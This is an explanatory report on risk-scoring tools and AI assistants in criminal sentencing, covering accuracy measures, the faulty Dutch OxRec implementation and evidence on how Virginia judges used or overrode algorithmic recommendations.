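# Understanding and testing AI systems before judges rely on them in criminal sentencing

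## Risk scores and AI advice in criminal sentencing, and the case for testing them first

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Courts in the United States and several other countries consult these scores when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a guide for general readers, dates risk assessment in American criminal justice to the 1930s at the latest, though for decades an assessment meant the opinion of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer, and statistical scoring came later. More recently, judges have begun to try AI assistants that can summarise a case file, draft a ruling or propose a sentence. These assistants are built on language models, the technology behind chatbots.

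An error in one of these systems can add years to a prison sentence, and the judge may have no way of noticing it. Under one proposed safeguard, judges would not rely on such a system until they understood how it reaches its output and someone had tried it in a working court or tested it on randomly drawn cases.

### From conviction to sentence

Suppose a 22-year-old man with a job and two earlier convictions pleads guilty to burglary in an American state court. Before sentencing, a probation officer interviews him, collects his records and writes a pre-sentence report for the judge on the offence, his past and his circumstances. In some courts, the officer also completes a risk assessment instrument and includes the result in the report. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published a collection of real sentencing reports containing such scores in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the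 news organisation ProPublica. Eric Loomis's report also included a score, and his challenge to it reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016.

Most instruments use court records and a questionnaire, and give each fact a weight. In *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, D'Andrea and Christian (2025) sort the facts into static ones, which a person cannot change (a criminal record, the age at first arrest), and dynamic ones, which a person can change (unemployment, drug use). Suppose the instrument in this court has three items. It gives one point to anyone under 25, one point for a single earlier conviction or two points for more than one, and one point to anyone out of work. The defendant gets three points out of four. The makers found that about half of past offenders with three points reoffended within two years, so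 the estimate for him is 50%.

The judge may never see that number, because most tools report a band, such as "low", "medium" or "high". Bands are easy to misread. The American federal courts use a pretrial instrument with five levels, and according to The Appeal, fewer than 20% of people at the top level are charged with a new crime while on release. A reader might assume that level five means a risk of 80% to 100%.

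The judge then decides, with the score formally serving as advice to weigh alongside the lawyers' arguments, the harm to the victim, and aims unrelated to prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. But judges seldom control which instrument they are given. D'Andrea and Christian note that other institutions may develop, select and run the tools, and that judges and lawyers may have no formal training in them. So our judge could easily read "high risk" in the report without knowing that a third of the defendant's points came from his age.

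### Three kinds of system

The invented instrument adds up points, and the best-known real ones work in roughly the same way. COMPAS, a commercial product of Equivant (formerly Northpointe), appears in sentencing reports. The Public Safety Assessment, created by a private foundation, informs decisions about release before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes how the Public Safety Assessment works. It has nine factors, whose weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. The developers rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easy. COMPAS is harder to describe because Equivant discloses little about it, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a plain weighted sum.

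To build a trained prediction model, a developer supplies thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and a program finds which combinations of facts are associated with reoffending. A random forest, for instance, builds many decision trees and combines their predictions, so an officer can't work out the score by hand from a short table. These models aren't sharply distinct from points-based tools, since the weights in the Public Safety Assessment also came from data, but the important difference for a judge is whether a person can follow the whole calculation.

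Much of the sentencing software in Chinese courts also learns from past cases, but it estimates the sentence a court would normally give, whereas an American risk score estimates what the defendant will do. *China* (2025), a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes several of these systems. The 206 System, which the Shanghai High People's Court developed with the company iFlytek, extracts sentencing facts from old case documents and recommends sentences to judges and prosecutors. For drunk-driving cases, some courts have software that shows the average sentence in similar cases once the judge selects factors such as blood alcohol level. Jiangsu province's platform compares the judge's sentence with its own prediction and issues a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. Judges can disregard the recommendations.

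Language-model assistants take the text of a case file and produce a summary, legal memo, draft or recommendation. They have no fixed list of inputs and no weights that a lawyer could read off. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describes one such assistant, Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Learned Hand's founder told a Los Angeles radio station that court systems in ten states, including the Michigan Supreme Court, already use it.

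The risk scores that courts use in late 2026 are overwhelmingly the simple kind. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a study by the research institute RAND, calls risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of AI in criminal justice, but notes that comprehensive data on adoption remain limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most instruments in use rest on classical statistics. They could identify only one deployed example of advanced machine learning, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board, which is not a sentencing court. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026), a review of 56 studies of American tools, found no deep learning or language models in risk scoring. One reason is that the inputs are a handful of facts such as age, criminal record and employment, which leave little for a complex model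 to find. The evidence that machine learning beats older methods on these inputs is mixed.

Courts are also starting to use language models for clerks' work. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use a tool called Learned Hand, so far only for civil cases. The court's contract also covers criminal motions to exclude evidence and to reopen a conviction or sentence. In England, the government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, in June 2026. The technology was then "yet to be developed", according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). Ministers ruled out any role for it in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

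China has gone further. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court runs a language-model system that covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, and courts in dozens more cities are due to get it, according to South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes how Shenzhen judges work with such a model. The judge decides first, the model drafts reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them, so the model has no part in the decision itself. But prosecutors in a district of Tianjin have a model that generates ranges for sentences and fines in dangerous-driving cases, Global Times reported in February 2025.

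Courts and prison services are planning more uses of AI. South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged plan for judicial AI in December 2025, and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, lists improvements to sentencing and the assessment of reoffending risk among the plan's declared tasks. Michigan's prison service planned to start a pilot on 1 December 2026 of a system that helps assign prisoners to security levels after sentencing. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that their announcement does not explain how they calculated the figure, a familiar omission in publicity for such systems.

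### What "accurate" means

A claim like Michigan's could mean several things, and an example with round numbers helps to separate them. Suppose researchers apply the invented three-item instrument to 1,000 offenders, all of them living in the community, and follow everyone for two years. (Real studies are rarely so lucky, because people in prison have no chance to show whether they would have reoffended outside.)

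| Points | Tool's estimate | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All | | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Calibration is how closely the second column matches the last. The tool is well calibrated up to three points but badly off at four, where a judge would read 90% and the actual rate is 70%.

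AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, with a tie counting as half. The 300 reoffenders and 700 others form 210,000 pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in 140,500 of them and the two tie in 35,000, so the AUC is (140,500 + 17,500) / 210,000, or about 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.75 is good by the standards of the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of sentencing instruments with more than 500 people. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Correcting the faulty 90% to 70% would not change it, so a tool can have a good AUC and still give judges the wrong probability. Very few validation studies report calibration.

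Neither measure determines whom a court should call "high risk". Someone has to choose a cut-off score. With a cut-off of three points, the tool labels 300 of the 1,000 people high risk. Of these, 130 do not reoffend (false positives). Another 130 people reoffend after getting a lower label (false negatives), so the tool classifies 740 people correctly. Raising the cut-off to four points reduces the false positives to 30 and increases the false negatives to 230, but the tool still classifies 740 people correctly.

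So the two cut-offs are equally accurate, and the choice between them has to rest on something else. Moving from three points to four spares 100 people a label they did not deserve, and takes it off 100 people who go on to commit another offence. Which is better depends on how bad it is to keep a harmless person in prison longer, compared with how bad it is to let a preventable crime happen. More data cannot answer that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter", and the 22-year-old burglar shows who bears the consequences. He has three points. He is "high risk" under one cut-off and not under the other, with the same record and the same 50% estimate. (Nor does the bare count of correct answers impress much: a tool that called nobody high risk would get 700 right.)

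The best-known dispute in the field was about which of these measures to trust. Angwin and fellow journalists compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. They counted false positives and found that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. The company Northpointe replied with a measure similar to calibration, saying that Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to be rearrested.

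### The proposal and the argument for it

The safeguard combines three checks: understanding the rationale, a field trial and a random test.

Understanding a system's rationale means knowing which facts it uses, how it weighs them, and what its makers built it to predict or recommend. This takes a minute for the invented instrument, but examining a real one can turn up surprises. The Appeal explains that COMPAS began as software to help corrections departments manage cases, and that it predicts rearrest within two years. Rearrest is not the same as reoffending, since police arrest some people who have done nothing and many crimes lead to no arrest. Atkinson and Casagrande describe another instrument, the Static Risk Assessment, that gave people with a murder conviction a lower score because the convicted murderers in its data, many of whom were still in prison, seldom had later arrests. Anyone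 with a little knowledge of sentencing who read through the weights could have questioned that one.

A field trial takes place in a working court and compares decisions made with and without the tool, ideally by assigning cases at random. It is the only one of the three checks that observes what judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three easily confused questions. They distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice affects the judge's decisions. A good answer to one does not settle the others, since even an excellent predictor has no effect on decisions if judges disregard it.

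A more modest check is a random test, in which someone draws cases at random and examines the output, for example by recalculating the scores by hand. Drawing at random prevents anyone from choosing the cases that go well. If a probation officer had ticked "out of work" by mistake, our defendant would have gone from three points to four and from 50% to 90%, and a recalculation from his file would reveal the error. With a language model, the tester can submit the same file several times and see whether the proposed sentence changes.

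The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that its pilot tests Learned Hand on motions that judges have already decided. This is not a field trial, because a test on closed cases cannot show how the tool's draft would have influenced the judge. It is a random test only if the court picked the motions at random. Officials would not describe in detail their criteria for extending the tool to criminal cases. The company says it checks for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026.

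The proposal calls for the rationale in every case, plus either a field trial or a random test. Allowing either one is lenient, because a tool could qualify without anyone having watched a judge use it.

Others have made similar demands. Warren and colleagues want agencies to hold off on expanding risk tools until they have reliable audits, human oversight and a route for redress. Oh wants Korean courts to have interpretable models before they deploy any system. D'Andrea and Christian ask what legislation could guarantee rigorous testing before deployment in Canada, where criminal courts do not yet use AI-enabled risk tools. These recommendations are mainly for agencies, court administrations and lawmakers, whereas the proposal here sets a condition that must be met before a judge relies on the advice.

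The argument for it has four premises:

1. Flawed tools reach courts.
2. Judges may rely on them uncritically, which means following the output without checking whether it is sound in general or fits the case.
3. The checks would reveal the flaws.
4. Judges or courts would act on what the checks reveal.

The first premise has a clear example in OxRec, a risk tool that the Dutch probation service used in advising courts from 2018 to 2026 despite its serious faults. The second is a common worry among people who work in courts. One Los Angeles judge feared that colleagues would take a machine's tentative ruling as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Together, these two premises mean that there is harm to prevent, and the other two mean that the checks would prevent it.

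The argument needs all four. If judges mostly ignore the scores, a bad tool does little damage and testing it gains little. If neither inspecting the weights nor checking a sample of cases can reveal the tool's flaws, a pass would only give it undeserved credibility. And if a court learns that its tool overstates risk but keeps using it, the testing changes nobody's sentence.

The four premises also leave out the harm that delay can do. Unaided judges make mistakes and have biases of their own, so if a tool would have improved their sentences, defendants receive worse ones during testing. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, does not claim that his product is free of bias, but he argues that a machine's advantage over a human being is that people can test it. Supporters of the proposal could agree with him and still ask to see the results before judges use the tool.

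## A faulty Dutch risk tool that advised courts from 2018 to 2026

The Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2018. It suspended the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report on the service's "risky use of algorithms". The inspectors had read the program code and concluded that the software had never calculated a risk as the tool's designers intended. Researchers had tested the model on more than 15,000 Dutch offenders, and its formula was public, but the worst mistakes arose when the service turned that formula into software.

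### How the tool was built and used

Seena Fazel and other researchers at the University of Oxford created OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method, to relate facts about these people to whether and how soon they reoffended. The resulting model adds weighted factors together to produce a score. For violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the score by 1.364 and misusing drugs raises it by 0.4117. A formula converts the score into a probability of reoffending within one or two years, with separate figures for any offence and for violent offences. For any offence within two years, a probability below 30% counts as "low", 30% to 50% as "medium" and above 50% as "high".

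Before adopting the tool, the service asked the developers to validate it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) followed 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation for two years. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, which is unimpressive but within the usual range for such instruments. The model also greatly overestimated how often Dutch offenders would reoffend, so the developers recalibrated it by lowering everyone's estimate in the same way, but kept the Swedish weights.

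The original model had fifteen inputs and the Dutch version has thirteen. The developers and the service dropped migration background because using it could amount to discrimination. They dropped severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch data did not record it. Eleven of the remaining inputs changed meaning. For example, the Swedish data counted a person as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counts volunteers and people looking after their children.

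Probation officers had to complete OxRec for every advisory report. An officer first collected information about the person's work, housing and attitudes, then answered the thirteen questions. The software entered the probability and the risk band in the report and immediately prompted the officer for their own final judgement. Officers could depart from the tool but had to give reasons. The report then went to the prosecutor or the court. In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec just over 43,500 times a year.

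### What was wrong with it

The most serious fault was that the software swapped two formulas. The Dutch version has one for people who have been in prison and another for people who have not, and the software applied each to the wrong group. As a result, it overestimated the risk of people who had not been in prison and underestimated the risk of those who had.

The software also had the wrong weight for drug misuse. The published weight for predicting any reoffending is 0.571, but the programmers had entered 0.512, so drug users got estimates that were too low.

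A simplified example shows how the two mistakes combine. In a Cox model, the probability of reoffending within two years is 1 − S^(e^score), where S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend in that time. Suppose S is 0.65 for prisoners and 0.70 for everyone else (invented values). A prisoner for whom only drug misuse adds to the score should have a score of 0.571 and a risk of 53%, which is "high". Using the other group's formula by mistake gives 47%, and the wrong drug weight lowers that to 45%, which is reported to the judge as "medium".

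Another mistake did no harm because the swap happened to cancel it out. The software classed anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as a non-prisoner, but the swap gave these people the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. The program's version history showed that all three software faults dated from 2018.

The inspectors also objected to how the Dutch version handled the two missing inputs. It gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Since a person either has a migration background or doesn't, this alone made every individual estimate differ from the original model's. The software also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, so its estimates for defendants with psychosis were too low. The inspectors accept such shortcuts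 for calculating the risk of a whole population, but not for advice about one person. The service could have had the model retrained without the two inputs, using the data it had collected since 2018.

Fazel disputed parts of this account in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He said that the errors arose in the local software, which the developers had no part in. That is a fair defence for the swap and the drug weight, but the inspectors trace the 30.75% figure to the developers. He also denied that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying the developers had adapted it for Dutch use. They adapted its overall level, but its weights still come from data on Swedish prisoners of the 2000s.

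### How many estimates were wrong, and in which direction

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did, and compared the results.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations with risk underestimated | 75% | 58% |
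| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The errors for violent reoffending are smaller because the two formulas that the software swapped are more alike there.

In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate said that the tool had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The report's figure is 21% of possible combinations of answers, not of real recommendations. Each combination counts once, whether it fits thousands of defendants or none, so the true share of faulty advice could be higher or lower.

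The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. The question about time in custody has four answers, three of which are six months or longer. If each answer appears equally often in the simulation, three quarters of the simulated people are longer-term prisoners, the group whose estimated risk the swap lowered. The service's real caseload also includes suspects and people sentenced without prison, whose estimated risk the swap raised. Severe mental illness presumably appears in half of the combinations, whereas Fazel puts the real share at no more than 3%. So the finding that OxRec mostly made people look less dangerous may not hold for the people it assessed.

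Fazel thinks the inspectors overstated the underestimation. He simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. But overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, and that doesn't help a defendant whose own estimate is 6 points too high. In the inspectors' figures for any reoffending, the net difference would be about 2 points, although the typical error is about 5.

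### Neighbourhood and income

Two of OxRec's thirteen inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood and their income level, would have been a problem even if the software had worked perfectly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both as likely proxies for race or nationality, so they can single out people with a migration background without mentioning that background.

Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had raised the issue in 2020. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* summarises his conclusion that the tool creates or reinforces the possibility of unequal treatment based on race or social class. The minister replied at the time that the neighbourhood score reflected socio-economic status, not ethnicity. The inspectors point out that neither the minister nor the service explained why it could not reflect both.

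Under the institute's rules, an organisation may use such inputs only if, among other things, it shows that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had never tested OxRec without them. It had also defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average, which makes it hard to argue that the score is needed. The inspectors concluded that the current use was prohibited. They did not measure whether people with a migration background received worse estimates.

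The government has left the matter open. In parliamentary questions and answers (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*), state secretary Claudia van Bruggen agreed that ignoring such factors could make risk estimates less realistic. She said the service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified distinctions.

### The service's reply and the suspension

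The justice ministry passed on the service's defence in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The service said that OxRec supported officers' professional judgement but never decided anything, and that officers could use it as a "mirror" to check their own view.

The inspectors found some support for this. The training material told officers that the tool could not replace their judgement, and some of the five officers they interviewed said they could certainly depart from it. But a training podcast also told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It suggested that an officer who disagreed with the tool might check whether the score was only a point or two from the next band, and adjust their judgement accordingly. Interviewees said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment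 and could decide doubtful cases. Officers' final judgements matched the tool's in 78% of cases, though nobody knows how many would have matched without it. The screen did not show officers the weights, so they could not see what had raised a score.

The inspectors reported their first findings to the service and the ministry in mid-2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn but kept using the tool until February 2026. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026) answered that the service had not stopped sooner because the change affected many officers and new working arrangements took time to prepare. Officers now write their advice without OxRec, and a colleague reviews it as a safeguard.

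The service intends to bring the tool back once it has verified the software and made the other improvements. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. The tool's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, was last updated four days after the suspension. It lists the tool as "in development" and notes that the Dutch validation is being repeated. There is no sign that OxRec has returned to use.

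### What is known about its effect on judges

Very little is known about how OxRec affected sentences. Its estimates appeared in the reports that judges read, and the inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention them. But the courts publish only some of their judgments, and a mention does not show that the estimate changed the sentence. An internal ministry note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions on detention and punishment, but OxRec was only one part of that advice.

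The inspectors did not study what judges did with the estimates. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the advice, let alone the sentences, because the advice rested on human judgements that cannot be reconstructed. When a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people wrongly receiving heavier punishment, she answered no, but this is weak reassurance if nobody can establish whether the faults affected sentences.

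DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that Jessica Westerik, the director of the probation service, could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. No one has published evidence either way.

### Which checks would have exposed the swap

In *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022) call OxRec the most transparently reported risk tool they know of, and point out that its developers had published every weight and the final formula. A judge or lawyer who read the publications could have asked why psychosis added nothing to a Dutch defendant's score, or why his neighbourhood counted towards it. But the publications did not show the swap, so a careful reader would have become more confident in a calculation that the service's computers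 were not performing.

A model is valid if its predictions match what people go on to do, and an implementation is correct if the software calculates what the model prescribes. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71. That supports the model, but it could not have revealed a programming error in the Netherlands. The Dutch validation could not have revealed one either, because the researchers took their data from existing records before the service started using its software. The service also uses two other tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in how the software scores them, but no evidence that anyone had validated them on Dutch offenders.

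Recalculating a few scores by hand could have exposed the swap in an afternoon. The checker needed only the thirteen answers from a file, the published formula and a calculator. For most people, the recalculated score for any reoffending would have differed from the software's, so even a small random sample would probably have been enough. The exceptions were people with short spells in custody and no drug problem, for whom the mistakes cancelled out. Scores for violent reoffending would have differed by only about a point on average, which a checker might have mistaken for rounding. The recalculation also had to be done outside the software, because re-entering the answers there would have returned the same wrong number. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the software followed the formula, and would not have tested the old Swedish weights or the neighbourhood score.

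The service never compared the tool's predictions with later outcomes after adopting it, so what a comparison would have shown can only be guessed at. The result would have depended largely on the measure used. The swap lowered the estimates for people who had spent six months or more in prison but kept them in the same order, so the AUC within that group would have changed little. Checking calibration would have revealed more if researchers had examined each group separately. These longer-term prisoners would have reoffended more often than predicted, and people who had not been in prison would have reoffended less often. In a pooled analysis, the two errors could have partly offset each other.

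A field trial would have been a less direct way to find the fault. Suppose the service had included the score in a randomly chosen half of its reports and found that it made no difference to sentences or reoffending. Researchers could have blamed the Swedish data, officers who ignored the tool, or the difficulty of predicting crime, and they would have been much less likely to suspect a programming error. Under the proposal, a court that understood the formula and chose a field trial over a random test would have met both conditions even though the swap remained.

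In their first investigation of an algorithm, the inspectors found the fault by comparing the source code with the published formula. The service could have made the same comparison in 2018, but its software tests were too weak to catch the error, and no single person or body was responsible for maintaining the tool.

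## How far judges follow algorithmic advice

Dutch probation officers' final judgements matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, but nobody knows whether the officers followed the tool or would have reached the same conclusions without it. Most claims about how judges use algorithms have the same problem. This uncertainty matters because the case for testing rests partly on the premise that judges may rely on a tool without checking its output.

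Several other things are easy to mistake for uncritical reliance. A judge may think a case through and agree with good advice. A judge may also anchor on the tool's figure, adjusting too little from it while believing that the decision is independent. In automation bias, which is closer to what critics have in mind, the judge accepts the machine's advice and stops looking for evidence against it. Sometimes an institution relies on the tool. When a sentencing commission or probation service builds a tool into its paperwork, the tool affects sentences even though no individual judge decided to trust it.

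### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Imagine three judges who each sentence 100 people with the help of the same tool. In ten of the cases, the tool's recommendation is faulty because somebody entered a wrong fact.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that agree with the tool | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Decisions that would have agreed anyway | 78 | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty recommendations followed, out of 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

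All three judges agree with the tool's recommendations 80% of the time. Judge A would have reached almost the same decisions without it. The tool has a large effect on Judge B, who still rejects nearly all the faulty advice, as a court would hope. Only Judge C relies on it uncritically, following 80% of its recommendations whether they are faulty (eight of ten) or sound (72 of 90).

An agreement rate fills in only the top row. To fill in the middle row, researchers need comparable cases in which the judge had no tool. For the bottom row, they need to know which recommendations were wrong, and hardly anyone in a real court knows that. Researchers may therefore learn little from a high agreement rate. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges followed a bail tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not change significantly.

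### A tick on a form in Virginia

The most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set out to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. The state's sentencing commission built a points-based tool to identify them, and in July 2002 courts across the state began using it for drug, larceny and fraud convictions. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet. If the defendant scores below a cut-off, the cover page has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which can mean probation or a shorter term in a local jail. The judge can find the score in the worksheets, but it is less prominent than the tick.

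Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the cut-off to measure the tick's influence. People who score just below and just above it are very similar, but only one group gets a tick. If their sentences differ sharply, the tick is the likely reason. The comparison would fail if officials had adjusted scores to get the result they wanted, so Stevenson and Doleac checked whether age, criminal record or the guideline sentence also jumped at the cut-off, and found no sign that they did.

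People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. So if a clerical error pushed 100 people just over the cut-off, roughly six more of them would be locked up. Even so, judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases in which the form made one.

The tool's influence also faded. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later on. Judges may have responded at first because the tool was new and they had just been trained in it, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. Neither explanation suggests that judges deferred more over time, as one would expect if they had developed automation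 bias.

Agreement rates vary widely between judges, though. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal Judicature, covers 7,416 Virginia offenders with completed worksheets from the 2016 fiscal year. Overall, 42% of those with a low-risk score received an alternative sentence, but the figure was 7% for one judge and 85% for another. The second judge may have relied heavily on the score or may have been lenient with everybody, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

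Virginia judges also did not have to explain ignoring the tick. They must give written reasons for departing from the state's guidelines, but for a low-risk defendant both the guideline sentence and the alternative count as compliance. Dutch officers did have to give reasons for departing from OxRec, which may explain part of their much higher agreement rate. Some of Virginia's overrides were also hardly the judge's decision, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions there come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence have already negotiated.

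### How judges read a missing tick

The Virginia tool could only recommend leniency. Defendants it did not recommend for leniency were supposed to get whatever the guidelines already prescribed, so the tool should have reduced imprisonment overall. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after 2002 for defendants who were eligible for the tool, using ineligible defendants to account for other changes over time. They found no overall reduction. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* likewise reports that such reforms in Virginia and Kentucky had little or no impact on incarceration rates.

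Judges seem to have taken the absence of a tick as a warning. The commission had originally set the cut-off to pick out the quarter of defendants with the lowest risk, so a person could miss it and still be fairly unlikely to reoffend. Testing the arithmetic would not reveal this misreading, but understanding why the cut-off was set there could correct it.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite design. A high score raised the upper limit of the guideline sentence, and a low score left the guideline unchanged. Yet after the tool's introduction, average sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gives judges some protection if someone they treated leniently commits another crime. A judge who uses a score this way may have little faith in its accuracy. The protection comes from having a score that somebody else produced,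 so a faulty score would provide it too.

### Why judges override

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges overrode the tool because they had spotted its mistakes. They used a random forest to build a second risk score from court records. If judges had been correcting errors in the official score, their overrides should have lined up with the second score, but they did not. The result doesn't support treating frequent overrides as a sign that judges are catching errors, though it isn't conclusive, because judges may notice things that neither score includes, such as remorse.

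Age was a much better predictor of when judges would depart from the score. The tool gives 13 points to anyone under 30, but only nine to someone with five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and less culpable. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive an alternative than older people with the same score and guideline sentence. A judge who treats youth this way might well disregard the point that the 22-year-old burglar received for his age, without doubting that age helps to predict reoffending.

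In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the tool. Fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. People will disagree about whether leniency toward young defendants justified incarcerating more people overall.

Practical obstacles often kept judges from following the advice. In a survey of 85 Virginia judges described in *Assessing Risk*, 70% rated local treatment programmes as less than adequate, and another 5% called them virtually non-existent. "The problem is the lack of useful alternatives," one judge wrote. The sentencing records fit this explanation. In the areas with the fewest treatment resources, 44% of the low-risk offenders in the analysis received an alternative without jail, compared with 71% in the areas with the most. A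 judge with no drug programme to send people to may therefore override even an accurate tool.

Some overrides appear to disadvantage Black defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study led by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and larceny convictions. (The university calls the tool AI, but it is a points worksheet.) When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges declined it disproportionately often for Black defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely to receive an alternative than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found a racial gap of about 3 percentage points among defendants with high scores, but no significant gap among those with low scores. The unequal treatment appears at different risk scores in the two analyses, but in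 both it arises when judges use their discretion.

Ho also concludes that following the tool reduces both imprisonment and reoffending. Low-risk defendants who got the recommendation were more likely to stay out of jail and prison. The increase was 6% in larceny cases, 11% in fraud cases and 16% in drug cases. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because people without a recommendation were more likely to be incarcerated. The claim about reoffending is weaker. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted the tool's recommendation of an alternative, compared with 26% when the judge imprisoned them instead. But judges presumably imprisoned the people who worried them most, and those people may have been more likely to reoffend anyway. Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of the cut-off, who are more alike. Those just above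 it went to prison or jail more often and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

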